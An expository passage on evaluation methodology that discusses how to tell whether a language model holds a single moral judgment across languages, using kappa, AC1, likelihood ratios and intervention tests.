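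Kappas well below 1 are common when models evaluate text in several languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the highest kappa was 0.54, for GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts that study's average at about 0.3. A high kappa does not mean the judgments are right. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge model had a kappa of 0.55 on a test where it was 56% accurate, but 0.24 on a test where it was 74% accurate.

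Kappa also becomes uninformative when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters who checked edited dilemmas agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of zero. One rater answered yes every time and the other 98 times, so their agreement was exactly what would be expected by chance at those rates.

*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of professional ethics, uses Gwet's AC1 instead for this reason. For two possible answers, AC1 sets the expected agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "permissible" answers. In the example, the expected agreement falls from 68% to 32%, and the coefficient for 76% agreement rises to 0.65. But two unrelated sets of verdicts, which agree 68% of the time, would still score 0.53. AC1 counts a shared preference for one answer as genuine agreement, and here that preference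 is the rival explanation for why the verdicts match. A better remedy is to choose dilemmas on which the model's verdicts are more evenly split.

A model may give the same answer in different languages because the question is easy, and comparing it with other models can help show whether this is the case. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested eight Gemma and Qwen models on exam questions in 20 languages. Each model generally agreed with itself across languages more than with other models in the same language, so easy questions alone cannot explain its consistency. Agreement across languages was lower in the humanities than in science and mathematics.

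*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy when measuring agreement between models, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The correction requires right answers, so it would not work for most dilemmas, but models' answers to them could still be compared.

### How much one agreement is worth

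An agreement supports the idea of a single judgment only to the extent that it would be less likely otherwise. Suppose the model has one underlying verdict on each dilemma, and each language independently outputs the wrong one 5% of the time. The two languages agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

Compare this with the unrelated verdicts that agree 68% of the time. The evidence from one dilemma is then

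$$\frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{one judgment})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{unrelated})} = \frac{0.905}{0.68} \approx 1.33, \qquad \frac{P(\text{differ} \mid \text{unrelated})}{P(\text{differ} \mid \text{one judgment})} = \frac{0.32}{0.095} \approx 3.4$$

An agreement across languages favours a single underlying judgment by only 1.33 to 1, while a disagreement favours unrelated verdicts by about 3.4 to 1, so it takes a little over four agreements to offset one disagreement.

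Agreement on the rarer verdict is stronger evidence of a single underlying judgment. The table is based on the assumption that the model with one judgment also outputs "permissible" 80% of the time in each language.

| Verdicts in the two languages | One judgment | Unrelated verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "permissible" | 75.25% | 64% | 1.18 to 1 for one judgment |
| Both "not permissible" | 15.25% | 4% | 3.8 to 1 for one judgment |
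| Different | 9.5% | 32% | 3.4 to 1 for unrelated verdicts |

If a model usually answers "permissible", getting the same answer in Hindi is weak evidence of a single underlying judgment. Agreement across languages in condemning an act provides more than three times as much evidence.

Small ratios multiply into large ones over many dilemmas. Using the overall ratios, 90 agreements and 10 disagreements favour one judgment by about 800,000 to 1, provided the dilemmas are not near-duplicates of each other. With 76 agreements and 24 disagreements, unrelated verdicts are favoured by about 1,700 to 1. A large ratio shows only which of the two hypotheses fits better, and both may be wrong. If agreement stayed at 76% over 1,000 dilemmas, it would be too low for one judgment and far above the 68% expected from unrelated verdicts. The model might, for instance, share its verdicts across languages on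 some kinds of dilemma and not on others.

### Two copies that match

The ratio of 800,000 to 1 in the example is evidence against unrelated verdicts, but not against separate copies. Suppose the model stores one verdict for English and another for Hindi, and reports each without error. Because it learned both from similar texts, the copies are both "permissible" on 75.25% of dilemmas, both "not permissible" on 15.25%, and different on 9.5%. A single judgment reported with output errors would produce the same percentages. Any given pair of answers is therefore as likely under one explanation as under the other, so the ratio is 1 for each dilemma and still 1 for a thousand.

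Asking each question repeatedly can separate random variation from stable differences, but it cannot show whether the answers came from one stored judgment or separate copies. If the 5% errors were random on each attempt, repeated English replies would sometimes differ, whereas two error-free copies would give the same answers every time. But one judgment could also produce stable disagreements, for example if the model always misread a certain word in Hindi, and separate copies could produce varying replies if the model were uncertain in both languages.

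Testing more languages does not settle whether a model has a single underlying judgment. If a model learned a separate judgment in each of twelve languages from translations of the same texts, its answers could agree as closely as if they all came from one judgment. Consistency training creates the same ambiguity, because it rewards matching answers whether or not the model has merged its separate judgments.

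### One judgment can give two answers

Inferring two judgments from disagreement is no safer than inferring one from agreement. A single judgment with an independent 5% error rate in each language produces different verdicts on 9.5% of dilemmas. For factual questions, the model's last layers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in the target language, and the response variance that Piratla and colleagues studied can make two replies differ even when the model's most likely answer is the same in both languages.

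Random sampling can even bring kappa down to zero. Suppose a model answers "permissible" with 80% probability on every dilemma in every language. Its disposition is the same in each language, but an English reply and a Hindi reply will differ 32% of the time, as often as the unrelated verdicts in the example. Repeated sampling would reveal the cause, because two English replies to the same dilemma would differ just as often.

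A model may also apply the same view more strictly in one language. Suppose it rated dilemmas from 1 to 10 by how wrong the action was, and condemned everything from 5 upwards in English but only from 7 upwards in Chinese. Its verdicts would differ on every case rated 5 or 6. As noted earlier, a difference in strictness can explain only some of the changes that Li and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues point out that people's moral judgments can also shift when they use a foreign language. One proposed explanation is that the foreign language weakens emotional reactions, in which case the shift would not require a second set of values.

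### What an evaluator can report

An evaluator who has only a model's answers can report how often its verdicts agree across languages and whether that is more than its preference for one answer would predict. For example, a report might say, "On 500 dilemmas, the model's English and Hindi verdicts agreed 90.5% of the time. It answered 'permissible' 80% of the time in each language, which would by itself produce 68% agreement." The report should also give the agreement between two wordings in the same language. Raw figures for disagreement between languages, such as those from Farid and colleagues, are hard to interpret without these baselines. The report should also say whether the developer trained the model for consistency, if the evaluator knows.

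These figures support the claim that the model's verdicts are consistent on the dilemmas and in the languages tested, but the evaluator can't conclude from them that the model has a single moral view.

Testing small changes to the dilemmas would strengthen the evidence. An evaluator could remove the harm from a story, or change who gave consent, and check whether the verdict changes in every language. A model that relies on a default answer would give the same verdict each time. Irrelevant changes, such as a different name or town, should not change the verdict in any language. If the same details matter in every language, the model is less likely to be reasoning differently in each one, though it could still have learned separate copies of the same reasoning from similar texts.

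To test for separate copies, a researcher needs to teach the model something its training data cannot already contain in several languages. The researcher could train it in English on an invented rule, such as a duty that members of a fictional profession owe their clients, and then ask about new cases in Hindi. The model should first be able to apply the rule to new English cases, since otherwise it may only have memorised the examples. Success in Hindi would be good evidence that the two languages share at least part of the process that produces the verdict. Failure would be harder to interpret, for the same reasons as a failed edit.

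A researcher with access to the model's internals could also make corresponding changes to the hidden state during the English and Hindi versions of a dilemma. Xu and colleagues did something close to this with their steering vectors from Chinese text. To test whether a model normally relies on a steering vector's direction, a researcher would have to remove that direction from the hidden state and see whether the verdicts change in every language.
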